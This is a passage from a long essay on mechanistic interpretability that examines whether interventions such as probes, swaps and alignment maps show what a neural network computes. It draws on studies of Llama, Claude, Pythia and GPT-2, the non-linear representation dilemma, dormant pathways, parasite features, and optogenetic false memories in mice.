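The researchers also studied how the model encodes the sum. They trained probes on ordinary additions to recover the sine and cosine of 2πn/T, where n is the sum and T is a period. Each pair is like a dial whose hand goes round once every T numbers. With a period of 10, the hand shows the last digit, and with a period of 2, it shows whether the number is even or odd. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit base-10 arithmetic. This may explain the answers that were wrong by exactly 100, since numbers such as 14 and 114 give the same reading on all six dials.

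Turning these dials also affected answers on the cyclic tasks. "Four months after March" gives the sum 4 + 3 = 7, so turning the hands to the positions for 6 should change the answer from July to June. These interventions generally moved the model's answers towards the target, although the probes had not been trained on questions about months. But the researchers had to amplify the signal to ten times its normal strength, and they suggest that these features alone may not fully override what later layers do. They traced the addition to 28 units in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total, and found that these units fall into groups, each handling one period.

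Yetman objected that evidence from one task supports only a claim about that task. The Llama results partly answer this objection, because parts that the researchers found using ordinary sums also had predictable effects on questions about months, weekdays and hours. They support a claim about sums in general, though perhaps only small ones, in one fairly small model.

### Rewriting a thought in Claude

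Distributed alignment search looks for whichever directions make the swaps succeed, so a powerful enough search might succeed even if the network does not use the variable. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead used directions they had derived without reference to any particular algorithm. They tested Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

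For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change to the activations at a layer affects the model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over 1,000 passages to get one direction per word. To replace "spider" with "ant", they measured how far the activations extended along each word's direction, swapped these amounts, and left the rest of the activations unchanged. Unlike an interchange intervention, this doesn't copy anything from a run on another input.

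One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and after the swap it answered 6. This is the change predicted by a simple algorithm that identifies the animal from the description and then looks up how many legs it has. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the swap changed an intermediate step. Over 50 prompts of this type, with random replacements from the same category, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

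Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the swap changes the answer directly, which could happen if the direction for "spider" partly contains "8". They compared swaps of the intermediate word with swaps of the answer at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model used the animal before it computed the number of legs.

They also tested whether other directions could have the same effect. They averaged the activation patterns from separate prompts that implied the same intermediate idea, then split this average into a part made from the word directions and a remainder. The word-direction part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed it as predicted in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held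 the word directions at their original values. So the part that accounts for most of the variance in the recorded activations isn't necessarily the part that later steps use.

If the model has a general representation of France, rather than one for each question, a single swap should change its answers to many kinds of question. In the researchers' example, swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But in a larger test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Failures were most common where the original word's direction had been only weakly active, and swaps of number words failed especially often. Gurnee and colleagues say that the model may handle small numbers by some other route, or may represent them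 along directions that don't match the ones for number words. Either explanation could account for a failed swap, so the failure doesn't show that the model has no bearer for the number.

Another of their experiments used passages in Spanish that never named the language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer when they asked what the language was, and changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author in that language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. Across eight passages, the name of the language was about equally easy to read from the activations in every task, so they couldn't have learned from reading it which tasks depended on it. The direction for "Spanish" is a bearer of the language when the model names the language or reasons from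 it, but the model must rely on something else to keep writing in Spanish.

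## Which mappings are allowed?

The searches in Llama and Claude were for directions, which are straight lines in the space of a network's activations. The definition of causal abstraction requires only a permitted change of coordinates, which needn't involve straight lines, so researchers have to decide which changes to permit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if we permit every reversible change, however complicated. The paper calls such a change an *alignment map* (the term is unrelated to AI alignment). It proves that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, provided the network meets a few conditions. If the circuit with B1 and B2 matches all such networks, we learn nothing about a particular network by finding that the circuit matches it.

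### How the theorem works

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. We could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network give that answer.
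4. The network is big enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly satisfy the second assumption before training, if we treat their weights as exact real numbers. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. A network can violate the assumption by discarding details it doesn't need, as the small hand-built network for the matching task does. Two smiles and two frowns both leave h3 and h4 at 0, so the theorem doesn't apply to that network. The third assumption can fail in language models, because their vocabularies may include words that no activations would make them produce, but this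 seems to be rare.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. As a simple case, suppose a network answers all 16 inputs of the matching task correctly, and one of its layers has three units. We number the inputs by reading each as a binary number, so (1,1,1,0) is input 14 and (1,1,0,0) is input 12.

1. Record the layer's activations on each input. Give the activations for input 14 the new coordinates (14,14,14), those for input 12 the coordinates (12,12,12), and so on. Assign the first coordinate to B1 and the second to B2, and leave the third spare. Each coordinate now identifies the input by itself, so we can look up B2 from the second one.
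2. Take a run on input 14 and swap in B2 from input 12. The coordinates become (14,12,14). No ordinary run has these coordinates, so we are still free to decide which activations they stand for.
3. Work out the algorithm's answer. B1 is 1 on input 14 and B2 is 1 on input 12, so the answer should be yes. Choose some activations that make the network answer yes, and let (14,12,14) stand for them.
4. Do the same for the other combinations.

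There are 16³ = 4,096 combinations, and only 16 occur in ordinary runs, so we can choose the effect of the other 4,080. We can't run out of activations to assign, because a small enough change to activations that produce "yes" will still produce "yes". Finally, we extend the map to the rest of the space while keeping it reversible. The method is the same for a deeper network, except that later layers must also record the results of earlier swaps.

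In his argument about the rock, Putnam also started with states that never repeat and labelled them in hindsight. His grouping covered only one run, and Chalmers replied that a real implementation must behave correctly in other circumstances too. The new map meets this requirement for every swap because we decided in advance what each swap would do. When we "set B2 to 1", we insert activations that we chose for their effect on the answer.

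The construction also resembles Chalmers's false implementation, in which every region recorded the whole history. Those records soon grew too long for any physical system. A coordinate in the proof is a real number with unlimited decimal places, so it can record everything without getting longer. Mallah's rules would exclude the construction because any one coordinate reveals the values of all the variables. But they also excluded the hand-built network, so we can't adopt them as they are.

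### Finding the maps in practice

The theorem says that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the original distributed alignment search experiments with three kinds of map:

- An *identity map* leaves the units as they are, and the search only chooses which units to group together.
- A *linear map* rotates the activations, as in the earlier experiments.
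- A *non-linear map* passes them through a second neural network, which is built so that every step can be undone.

In their version of the matching task, each object was a list of four random numbers. The networks had three layers of 16 units and answered more than 99% of inputs correctly. The researchers tried to match them to the usual circuit and to an algorithm that computes only B1 as a separate step. Identity maps generally did worst. With linear maps, interchange-intervention accuracy dropped substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the layer no longer held the verdicts in usable form. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer.

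They then tried untrained networks with random weights. The most complex maps still reached over 80% accuracy for the circuit with B1 and B2. An untrained network has no method for comparing pairs of objects, so the map must have supplied most of the method.

For one algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable and does everything else in a single step, accuracy stayed near 50%, the level of guessing, with all three kinds of map. The information was still in the network, but the third layer had compressed it into tiny differences. Two inputs with the same verdicts on both pairs could be as little as 0.0003 apart, while the closest inputs with different verdicts were about 0.015 apart. When the researchers trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it reached over 99% accuracy on those examples, presumably by memorising them, but it never got above 55% on the full training set.

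Geiger and colleagues write that Sutter's team found the maps strikingly hard to identify and that reversible networks couldn't learn them. This is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but the reversible networks learned the maps well in most of the other experiments.

The second set of experiments used Pythia language models, which were released with copies saved during training and had between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The task was to continue texts such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. If we swap in the value from a text where the first person gives, the model should answer "Kristi".

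Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm to untrained models of all four sizes with 100% accuracy. The maps were slightly less accurate on the two smaller models after training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' activations may have bunched together late in training, which would make the information harder to reach. They also tested five separately trained copies of the largest model and found no match for one copy that had learned the task. They suspect that the cause was poor settings for training the map, since they hadn't tuned these extensively.

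So the experiments succeeded even where the fifth assumption was false, and we can see why from the proof. If the source and the base are the same input, a swap changes nothing, so a network that gets this input wrong will still get it wrong. The theorem needs the fifth assumption to cover such cases. When the two inputs differ, the map determines which activations go in, so it can correct the network's mistakes. A test made up almost entirely of swaps between different inputs may therefore never reveal those mistakes.

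### Straight lines only

One way to block the theorem is to permit only linear maps. A rotation of three coordinates is fixed by three angles, so nobody could choose its effect on each of 4,080 combinations separately. The restriction also excludes the translation that turned the second matching circuit into the first, because "D1 and D2 agree" is not a linear function of D1 and D2.

In the experiments, linear maps often gave the results we would expect. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the names task after about 3,000 training steps, and the linear map's score rose with the model's accuracy. The complex non-linear map's score was nearly perfect throughout, including before training.

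Sutter and colleagues also ran a test where they knew which algorithm the network used. Given three pairs of objects, the network had to compute "(M1 and M2) or (M2 and M3)", where M1, M2 and M3 stand for whether the first, second and third pairs match. This is logically the same as "M2 and (M1 or M3)", but the two formulas give different algorithms. The first stores the two "and" results, and the second stores M2 and the result of "M1 or M3". The researchers trained some networks to hold the first algorithm's values in chosen units of the second layer, and others to hold the second's.

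| Algorithm built in by training | Linear map, same algorithm | Linear map, other algorithm | Non-linear map, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "and" results | close to 100% | about 75% | close to 100% |
| M2 and the "or" result | close to 100% | about 65% | close to 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, while non-linear maps couldn't distinguish it from the rival algorithm. But the test favoured linear maps, because training had put each value in its own set of units. It doesn't show how linear maps would perform on a network that had learned a curved code on its own.

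Researchers disagree about whether networks use curved codes. Geiger and colleagues list many studies that found variables with linear methods, in areas including arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and grammar. They also mention an argument from neuroscience that if a linear method can extract information, later parts of the system can probably read it easily too. But the studies are weaker evidence for linear codes than they seem, because their methods could only find linear codes.

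On the other side, Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks (which process a sequence one item at a time) to repeat a list of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its place in the list as a size, so one direction could hold the same symbol at several positions. A simplified version shows why linear maps fail here. Suppose two units encode B1 and B2 as a point. The point is 10 from the centre if B1 is 1 and 1 from the centre if B1 is 0. It lies on the second axis if B2 is 1 and on the first axis if B2 is 0. Suppose we take (10,0) as the base and (0,1) as the source, and copy only B2. The result should be (0,10). The only line from (10,0) to (0,10) is a diagonal, but copying the source's value along it gives (4.5, 5.5), which isn't one of the code's four points. Describing the points by distance and angle solves the problem. The base is at distance 10 and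 angle 0°, and the source is at distance 1 and angle 90°, so copying the angle gives distance 10 and angle 90°, which is (0,10).

The evidence from language models is harder to interpret, partly because people use "linear" in different senses. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues cite this as an example of a non-linear representation, while Geiger and colleagues cite the same paper as showing linear features with more than one dimension. A circle lies in a plane, and a linear map can pick out that plane. This is how the search in Llama could find sums encoded on several dials. Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has found a causal variable with a non-linear code in a large pretrained language model. This may be because few people have used methods that could detect one.

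Linear maps can also succeed too easily. Sutter and colleagues found that these maps sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, so even a rotation may learn part of the task. The researchers are inclined to think that the names task supports linear codes, but they say they can't justify this formally.

### A price on complexity

Describing two units by distance and angle seems reasonable, but using the 4,080 hand-picked assignments does not. One might therefore allow curved maps but accept a complicated map only if it scores better.

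It is hard to decide how much complexity to allow in a mapping for the sake of accuracy, a problem Sutter and colleagues call the *non-linear representation dilemma*. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network uses, but once we allow non-linear maps, we have no principled way to limit their complexity.

Researchers had the same argument about probes. A high score is ambiguous because a powerful enough probe can learn to compute a property even if the network doesn't compute it. Hewitt and Liang controlled for how much a probe could memorise, Pimentel and colleagues measured the trade-off between accuracy and complexity directly, and Voita and Titov preferred probes that gave the shortest overall description of the data. None of these proposals settled the matter. Interventions were supposed to avoid this ambiguity because they test the effects of activations, whereas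 probes only read them. The theorem shows that the problem remains, since a powerful enough map can also make interventions have the expected effects.

A map's complexity also depends on the tools we build it from. "Copy the angle" is a simple instruction in one notation, but a reversible neural network might need several layers to approximate it. If we set a single complexity limit for all networks, the maps it allowed would therefore depend partly on our notation.

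We can still learn something by using the same kind of map on different networks. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map matched the algorithm at every stage of training, so we can't infer from its success what the model had learned. Maps with one or two layers matched it perfectly only later in training. This comparison doesn't require agreement on how heavily to penalize complex maps, but it supports only a relative claim, that the trained model carries the variable in a more accessible form than the untrained one.

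### Success on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge a match by what it lets us predict. We see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, and we usually want to know what it will do outside that sample. Tasks are also open-ended, which is why we expected that a child who uses the circuit would cope with arrows as well as faces.

Huang and colleagues used only linear maps to locate variables in language models, and found that these variables helped to predict which variations of a task a model would get right. In one task, the model had to say whether a price lay between two numbers, and the price might be in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, a model succeeded when it fitted the new input into a template it already used.

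The names task gives more direct support. In the main experiments, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the largest model with entirely different names in the two sets. Even the non-linear map then failed on the untrained model, but on the trained model it still matched perfectly, and the linear map did fairly well. So the untrained model's perfect scores seem to have depended on particular names, while the trained model had something that worked for any name. In their main text, Sutter and colleagues mention only that the map failed, which could leave the impression that the test also counts against the trained model.

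A map can generalise well to new inputs of the same kind and still support the wrong algorithm. Testing on new sentences with familiar names did not expose the untrained model. In the matching task, each object was a fresh list of random numbers, so practically every object in the test set was new, yet the non-linear map reached over 80% with an untrained network. In the task with three pairs, both algorithms matched nearly perfectly on test inputs that the search hadn't used, although the researchers had built in only one of the algorithms. To separate two algorithms, we need inputs or swaps for which they predict different results.

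The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a difficulty that arises even with very simple maps. In its example, a system has two inputs, X1 and X2. A middle variable, X3, copies X1, and the output copies X3. Suppose we consider only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1). Now take an algorithm with one input, a middle variable that copies the input, and an output that copies the middle variable. We can match the algorithm's input to X2, its middle variable to X3 and its output to the system's output, even though X2 has no effect on the system's output.

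This match passes the test. On input (0,0), for example, forcing X3 to 1 makes the system output 1, and forcing the algorithm's middle variable to 1 makes the algorithm output 1. Yet the match makes X2 appear to cause the output, when X1 does. We see the mistake only if we try (1,0), where the system outputs 1 and the algorithm, which reads X2, outputs 0.

A commenter on the post generalises the point. For any system that matches an algorithm on a finite list of inputs, we can always construct a second system that behaves identically on that list but breaks the match on the next input. The post's author agrees and finds this unsurprising, since we need some assumption to get from observed inputs to new ones, but objects that the match was already wrong about the mechanism on the original two inputs. Another commenter suggests adding the condition "valid when X1 equals X2" to the algorithm.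 The author replies that this would make the predictions correct, but the explanation would still name the wrong cause.

The condition is worth adding anyway. As we saw, the information C carries about the second pair depends on whether the first pair always matches, and claims about mechanisms depend on such conditions too. We can test the claim that "this part carries B2 on these inputs". But the author is right that the condition doesn't repair the explanation. Changing X2 while holding X1 fixed has no effect, and we can discover this only by considering inputs that we had excluded. Researchers who test a bearer should therefore try to separate things that always go together in their data, as well as collecting more data of the same kind.

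### Natural parts and prior content

Some philosophers would restrict mappings on other grounds. Godfrey-Smith appeals to naturalness, which would allow "the voltage on this wire" but not a list of hand-picked states. This fits our reaction to the proof, but we lack an independent test of naturalness for a neural network. A single unit looks like a natural part to someone reading the code, but networks trained in the usual way often spread a variable over many units. Geiger and colleagues use a similar idea when they say that a match will predict new behaviour only if its bearers are native to the way the system works. However, they don't provide a way to recognise such bearers before seeing which predictions succeed.

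We could also let content restrict the mapping, as Shagrir does when he asks what a gate's states represent. But the content of the system's inputs and outputs isn't enough here, because the theorem already requires the algorithm's inputs and answers to be the network's. We can keep the meanings of A3, A4 and "yes" fixed and still move B2 to any coordinate we like.

So the content would have to belong to the parts in the middle. But Geiger and colleagues assign content to those parts according to the algorithm the parts implement. If the mapping determines which algorithm that is, we can't use the content to choose the mapping. With no limit on mappings, a network would also represent every variable of every algorithm for its task, which is far too much content. To restrict mappings by content, we need an account of what the middle parts represent that doesn't start from the mapping, and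 neither paper offers one.

### More than one match

Even a sensible restriction on the mappings may leave several candidates. Sutter and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who showed that several algorithms can match one network, and that one algorithm can match different parts of the same network.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If the voltage on B2's wire passes through an amplifier, the wire carries the verdict both before and after it, and we can call either stretch the bearer. An algorithm that computes only B1 as a separate step can match the same circuit as one that computes both B1 and B2, because it describes the circuit in less detail. The ambiguity between the two algorithms for three pairs of objects is more serious. Suppose the first two pairs match and the third doesn't. One algorithm stores which neighbouring pairs both match, and the other stores only that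 the second pair matches and that at least one of the others does. Neither set of stored values is enough to recover the other in every case. If both algorithms pass all our tests on the same layer, we can predict every answer but still don't know which values the layer carries separately.

### Implementing without explaining

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their permissive definition, because any mapping it allows lets us completely control the network in the algorithm's terms. If explaining a system means being able to say what would happen if things were different, they think it's hard to ask for more, at least for one fixed behaviour of one system at one time. They compare the theorem to Conant and Ashby's older result that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. People usually treat such results as discoveries about what successful behaviour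 requires, and the theorem could also serve as a recipe for controlling a network.

They deny that every implementation is a good explanation. To predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, we also need to know how it implements the algorithm. The mappings that help us predict this might differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

With this division, we don't need one rule for all mappings. We can also use experiments to address disagreements about complexity or linearity, by testing which explanations predict best. But the theorem's guarantee of control adds little to its third assumption, which already says that for any answer we want, some activations will produce it. In the three-unit example, we worked out the right answer ourselves and then inserted activations that produce it. The network only had to be able to output both yes and no,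 and to have a different state for each input.

The permissive definition therefore does little to locate a representation. In the proof, each coordinate records the whole input, and we could have assigned B2 the first or third coordinate instead of the second. If such a mapping is enough for implementation, then "the network implements the circuit" doesn't imply that any particular part carries the verdict on the second pair. We can make that further claim only if the mapping itself does little computation and still works on inputs where the patterns it could have memorised don't hold.

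## Does a successful rewrite show that the system uses the information?

A simple mapping can't write the algorithm into a network the way an unrestricted one can. But even with a simple mapping, we can change one part of a network, get exactly the output we predicted, and still be wrong about what that part normally does. We can also change a part the network relies on, see no effect, and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it. How easily we make either mistake depends on the kind of change.

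### Deleting, forcing and swapping

Researchers *delete* a part to see whether the system does worse without it, *force* it to a chosen value to see how the system responds, or *swap* in the value it had on another input. We have been calling a swap an interchange intervention.

Nobody can simply take a value out of a neural network, because the later layers always need some number to work with. To delete a neuron, researchers set it to zero, to its average, or to its value on an unrelated input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these edits on one scale. Suppose a neuron is at 4 when a language model reads a true statement and at 2 when it reads a false version of it. The midpoint, 3, favours neither verdict. If we run the model on the true statement and set the neuron to v, the *dose* is

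λ = 2(m − v)/Δ = 2(3 − v)/(2 − 4) = v − 3,

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the neuron's value on the false statement minus its value on the true one. Leaving the neuron at 4 is a dose of +1, the midpoint is 0, and a swap is −1. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −3. This "deletion" gives the later layers a signal for "false" that is three times as strong as the one from a real false statement.

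If deleting a part makes the system do worse, the system depends on that part, at least while everything else stays the same. But we don't learn what the system needs the part for. Cutting the power lead would also make the matching circuit fail, though the lead doesn't carry the verdict on the second pair.

Forcing a part to take a value shows that the system would respond to that value, but not that the part ever takes it on its own. Suppose the circuit has a test wire that stays at 0 on all 16 inputs but would set C to 1 if it were 1. Forcing the wire to 1 changes the answer, although the wire carries no information about the faces.

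Swapping avoids this mistake with the test wire, because the wire is at 0 in every run and swapping its value between runs does nothing. If swapping a whole wire changes the answer, the wire must differ between the two inputs, and that difference must affect the output. Swaps are therefore better evidence than the other two edits. But in a neural network we often swap a direction, which combines many units. Some of these units may then account for the difference between the inputs, while others produce the effect on the output.

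### A false memory in mice

Neuroscientists can force values too. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) reviews a method for marking the brain cells that are active during an experience and switching them on again later. Ramirez and colleagues used it in 2013 to give mice a false memory.

The experiment builds on a standard test of fear described in *Revolutions in Neuroscience*. A mouse explores an unfamiliar cage for a minute or two and then gets a shock to its feet. When it later returns to the cage, it freezes.

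*How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory* explains how the cells are marked. The mice carry an added gene that responds to c-fos, a gene that switches on in active neurons. Active cells then make a light-sensitive protein that causes them to fire under blue light. The drug doxycycline blocks the marking, so researchers take it out of the food to start marking and put it back to stop. They marked cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory.

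In an earlier study, Liu and colleagues had marked the cells that were active while mice learned to fear a cage. Switching these cells on with light was enough to make the mice show fear. But those cells might simply have triggered freezing, without carrying anything about the cage. The false-memory experiment, as *Neurophotonics Approaches for the Study of Pattern Separation* describes it, deals with this possibility by marking cells during a harmless experience:

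1. The mouse explored a neutral cage, A, and the cells active there became light-sensitive.
2. In a different cage, B, the mouse received shocks while light switched on the cells from A.
3. The mouse now associated the shocks with A, where it had never received one.

Activity in the marked cells therefore took the place of being in A when the mouse learned what to fear. Nothing frightening had happened when the cells were marked, so they can't have been cells for fear alone.

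The experiment combined forcing and swapping. The visit to A determined which cells fired in B, but the light determined when they fired. So we can't tell whether the information normally lies only in which cells are active or also in when they fire. We also can't tell whether the mouse needs these cells to recognise A, because other cells may carry the same information. To find out, we would have to silence these cells during a visit to A.

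It is also hard to tell exactly what the cells represent. It might be the whole cage, its smell, or the experience of exploring somewhere new. A long marking period can make this harder, because it can also mark cells that were active for other reasons. In *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation*, which uses the same method, mice came off the drug 24 hours before the event of interest, so cells active at any time that day could have become light-sensitive. A useful control is to mark cells in a third cage, C, switch those cells on during the shocks in B, and see whether the mouse then fears C and not A.

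The sleep study also shows that an animal can hold information that its behaviour doesn't reveal. Mice that had just met another mouse were kept awake for six hours, and later failed to recognise it. Switching on the marked cells restored their recognition, so the mice had apparently kept the information but couldn't retrieve it.

### Dormant pathways

In a neural network we can choose any direction and swap only the activations along it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, pointed out that a direction can pass this test by combining two unrelated ones. They illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output by way of three hidden units:

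h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3.

The input actually affects the output through h3. The unit h1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it *causally disconnected*. They call h2 *dormant* because it would affect the output if it changed, but it never does.

If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden units (h1, h2, h3) are (1,0,1) in the base run and (5,0,5) in the source run. Replacing h3 in the base run with its source value gives (1,0,5) and an output of 5, as expected. We can instead replace only the component along the diagonal between h1 and h2. The two runs differ by 4 on h1 and 0 on h2, so this replacement adds 2 to each. The hidden units become (3,2,1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This works because h1 differs between the runs and h2 affects the output, even though neither unit normally helps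 carry the input to the output.

To look for this in a real model, Makelov and colleagues used GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, and a task like the one with Juana and Kristi. In one example, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives some milk to someone, and the sentence stops before naming that person. The model has to continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found components in layers 7 and 8 that pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and components in layers 9 to 11 that use this information. They found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the two groups. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They then swapped activations between sentences with the names in opposite orders.

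The table gives the average fall in the model's preference for the right name. A fall of 100% leaves no preference on average, and a larger fall reverses the preference.

| Part swapped | Fall in preference | Answers that changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
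| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned MLP direction that lies in these dimensions, most of the direction's effect disappeared. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect, and they accept it as a faithful representation of the names' order.

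Dormant pathways might also explain why researchers could change a model's answers about a fact with a small edit to its weights, even in layers where the fact didn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work through a dormant pathway.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues deny that these directions are illusions in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Several of them helped develop distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). One of their objections is that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, although GPT-2 answers correctly 91.6% of the time. They would call this a failed search, since their own successful searches reach about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that this measure is too strict when several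 components contribute to an answer, because three contributions of this size would be enough to change it.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for disconnected parts can reject a direction that the network uses. In the small network, the direction of h3 is (0,0,1). It splits into a disconnected part, (0,−0.4,0.8), which leaves the output unchanged, and a remainder, (0,0.4,0.2). Swapping along the remainder alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so h3 appears to fail the test.

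This calculation depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues define a swap using directions of length 1, and if we stretch the remainder to match, the output is 5 and h3 passes. But the false direction also passes, because its remainder points the same way. Without stretching, the false direction gives 2.6 and looks better than h3. So neither version of the test can separate the two directions in this network. Wu and colleagues seem right that a faithful direction may have a disconnected part, since nothing in training keeps activations out of dimensions that later layers ignore. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between h3 and the false direction is artificial in their small network, because rotating the hidden units makes the false direction do what h3 did. They think the distinction is real in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have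 to mix different components.

### When a part does more than the whole

The comparison with the whole MLP doesn't depend on this dispute. Swapping the entire layer had an effect of −8 points, slightly opposite to the intended one, while swapping only the learned direction inside it had an effect of 46.7 points. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain that if we split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up to the effect of swapping the whole, at least for small changes. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole exactly when the rest has a negative effect. By this rule, the rest of the layer must have contributed about −55 points.

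Makelov and colleagues considered whether the MLP really carries the names' order twice, in two parts that cancel. They found this implausible, because their results suggest that most MLPs between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair.

Tanyel and Ayvaz blame much of the excess on how researchers train the directions. They studied the last state before the output, where swapping the whole state has the same effect as changing the whole input. When the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews, a direction from distributed alignment search moved its answer three times as far as changing the entire review did. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. The usual training objective rewards larger effects, so the search favors parts whose effect the rest of the state normally suppresses. When the researchers instead trained the directions to match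 the effect of changing the input, most of the excess disappeared, and this held in fourteen models. The usual search also found effects at places inside the networks where swapping the whole state had no significant effect.

Swapping the direction in the residual stream, which both sides take more seriously, also has a larger effect than swapping the whole state, 140.7% compared with 123.6%. This doesn't show that the direction is false, but we shouldn't count the extra 17 points in its favour. The control is to swap the whole state at the same place as the part and report both results together. This takes little extra work because it involves no training. If swapping the whole state has no effect, we need some other reason to think that two real effects are cancelling before we accept the result for the part.

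### Parasite features

In a dormant pathway, the direction that changes the output is inactive in normal runs. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a false match can occur without an inactive direction. It uses linear alignment maps, unlike Sutter's earlier work on unrestricted maps.

Suppose one layer of a language model stores the gender of a sentence's subject on one axis and its grammatical number on another. Gender is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and number is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Later layers use only the number value to choose the verb's form, making it plural if the value is above 0. The base sentence begins "The man", which gives (−3,−1), and the source sentence begins "The woman", which gives (3,−1). Both sentences take a singular verb.

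We swap only the component along the diagonal (1,1)/√2:

1. The base extends (−3 − 1)/√2 = −4/√2 along the diagonal, and the source extends (3 − 1)/√2 = 2/√2.
2. To give the base the source's value, we move it by 6/√2 along the diagonal, which is 3 on each axis.
3. The result is (−3 + 3, −1 + 3) = (0,2). Number is now above 0, so the verb turns plural.

If we swap in the other direction, from the man into the woman, we get (0,−4) and the verb stays singular. Someone who proposed that the model uses singular verbs for men and plural ones for women would count both swaps as successes. But swapping gender alone gives (3,−1), and the verb stays singular. Swapping number alone changes nothing, because both sentences have the same number. The diagonal has an effect only because it turns a difference in gender into a change in number.

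Sutter and colleagues call such a match a *parasite feature*. It joins a *discriminative direction*, which separates two kinds of input, to an unrelated *steering direction*, which changes the output. The model may use both directions all the time, but for different purposes.

The diagonal works here because the gender values are large. If they were only −0.5 and 0.5, the swap would give (0,−0.5) and the verb would stay singular. A rotation can't do better along this diagonal, because it reads the difference and writes the change along the same direction. A general linear map can read one direction, r, and write along another, w:

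h = h_b + (r · (h_s − h_b)) w,

where h_b and h_s are the activations in the base and the source. With r = (1,0) and w = (1,3), every unit of difference in gender adds 3 to number. The base (−0.5,−1) becomes (0.5,2), and the verb is plural again.

The amplification has to be strong enough to move any input across the boundary when the source is of the other kind, but weak enough not to do so when the source is of the same kind. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists if the two directions aren't parallel and

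gap/spread > (maximum + threshold)/(2 × separation).

- The *threshold* is how far along the steering direction the output changes.
- The *gap* is the distance between that threshold and the nearest input.
- The *maximum* is the largest value that any input has along the steering direction.
- The *separation* is how far each kind of input lies from the midpoint along the discriminative direction.
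- The *spread* is how much inputs of the same kind differ along the discriminative direction.

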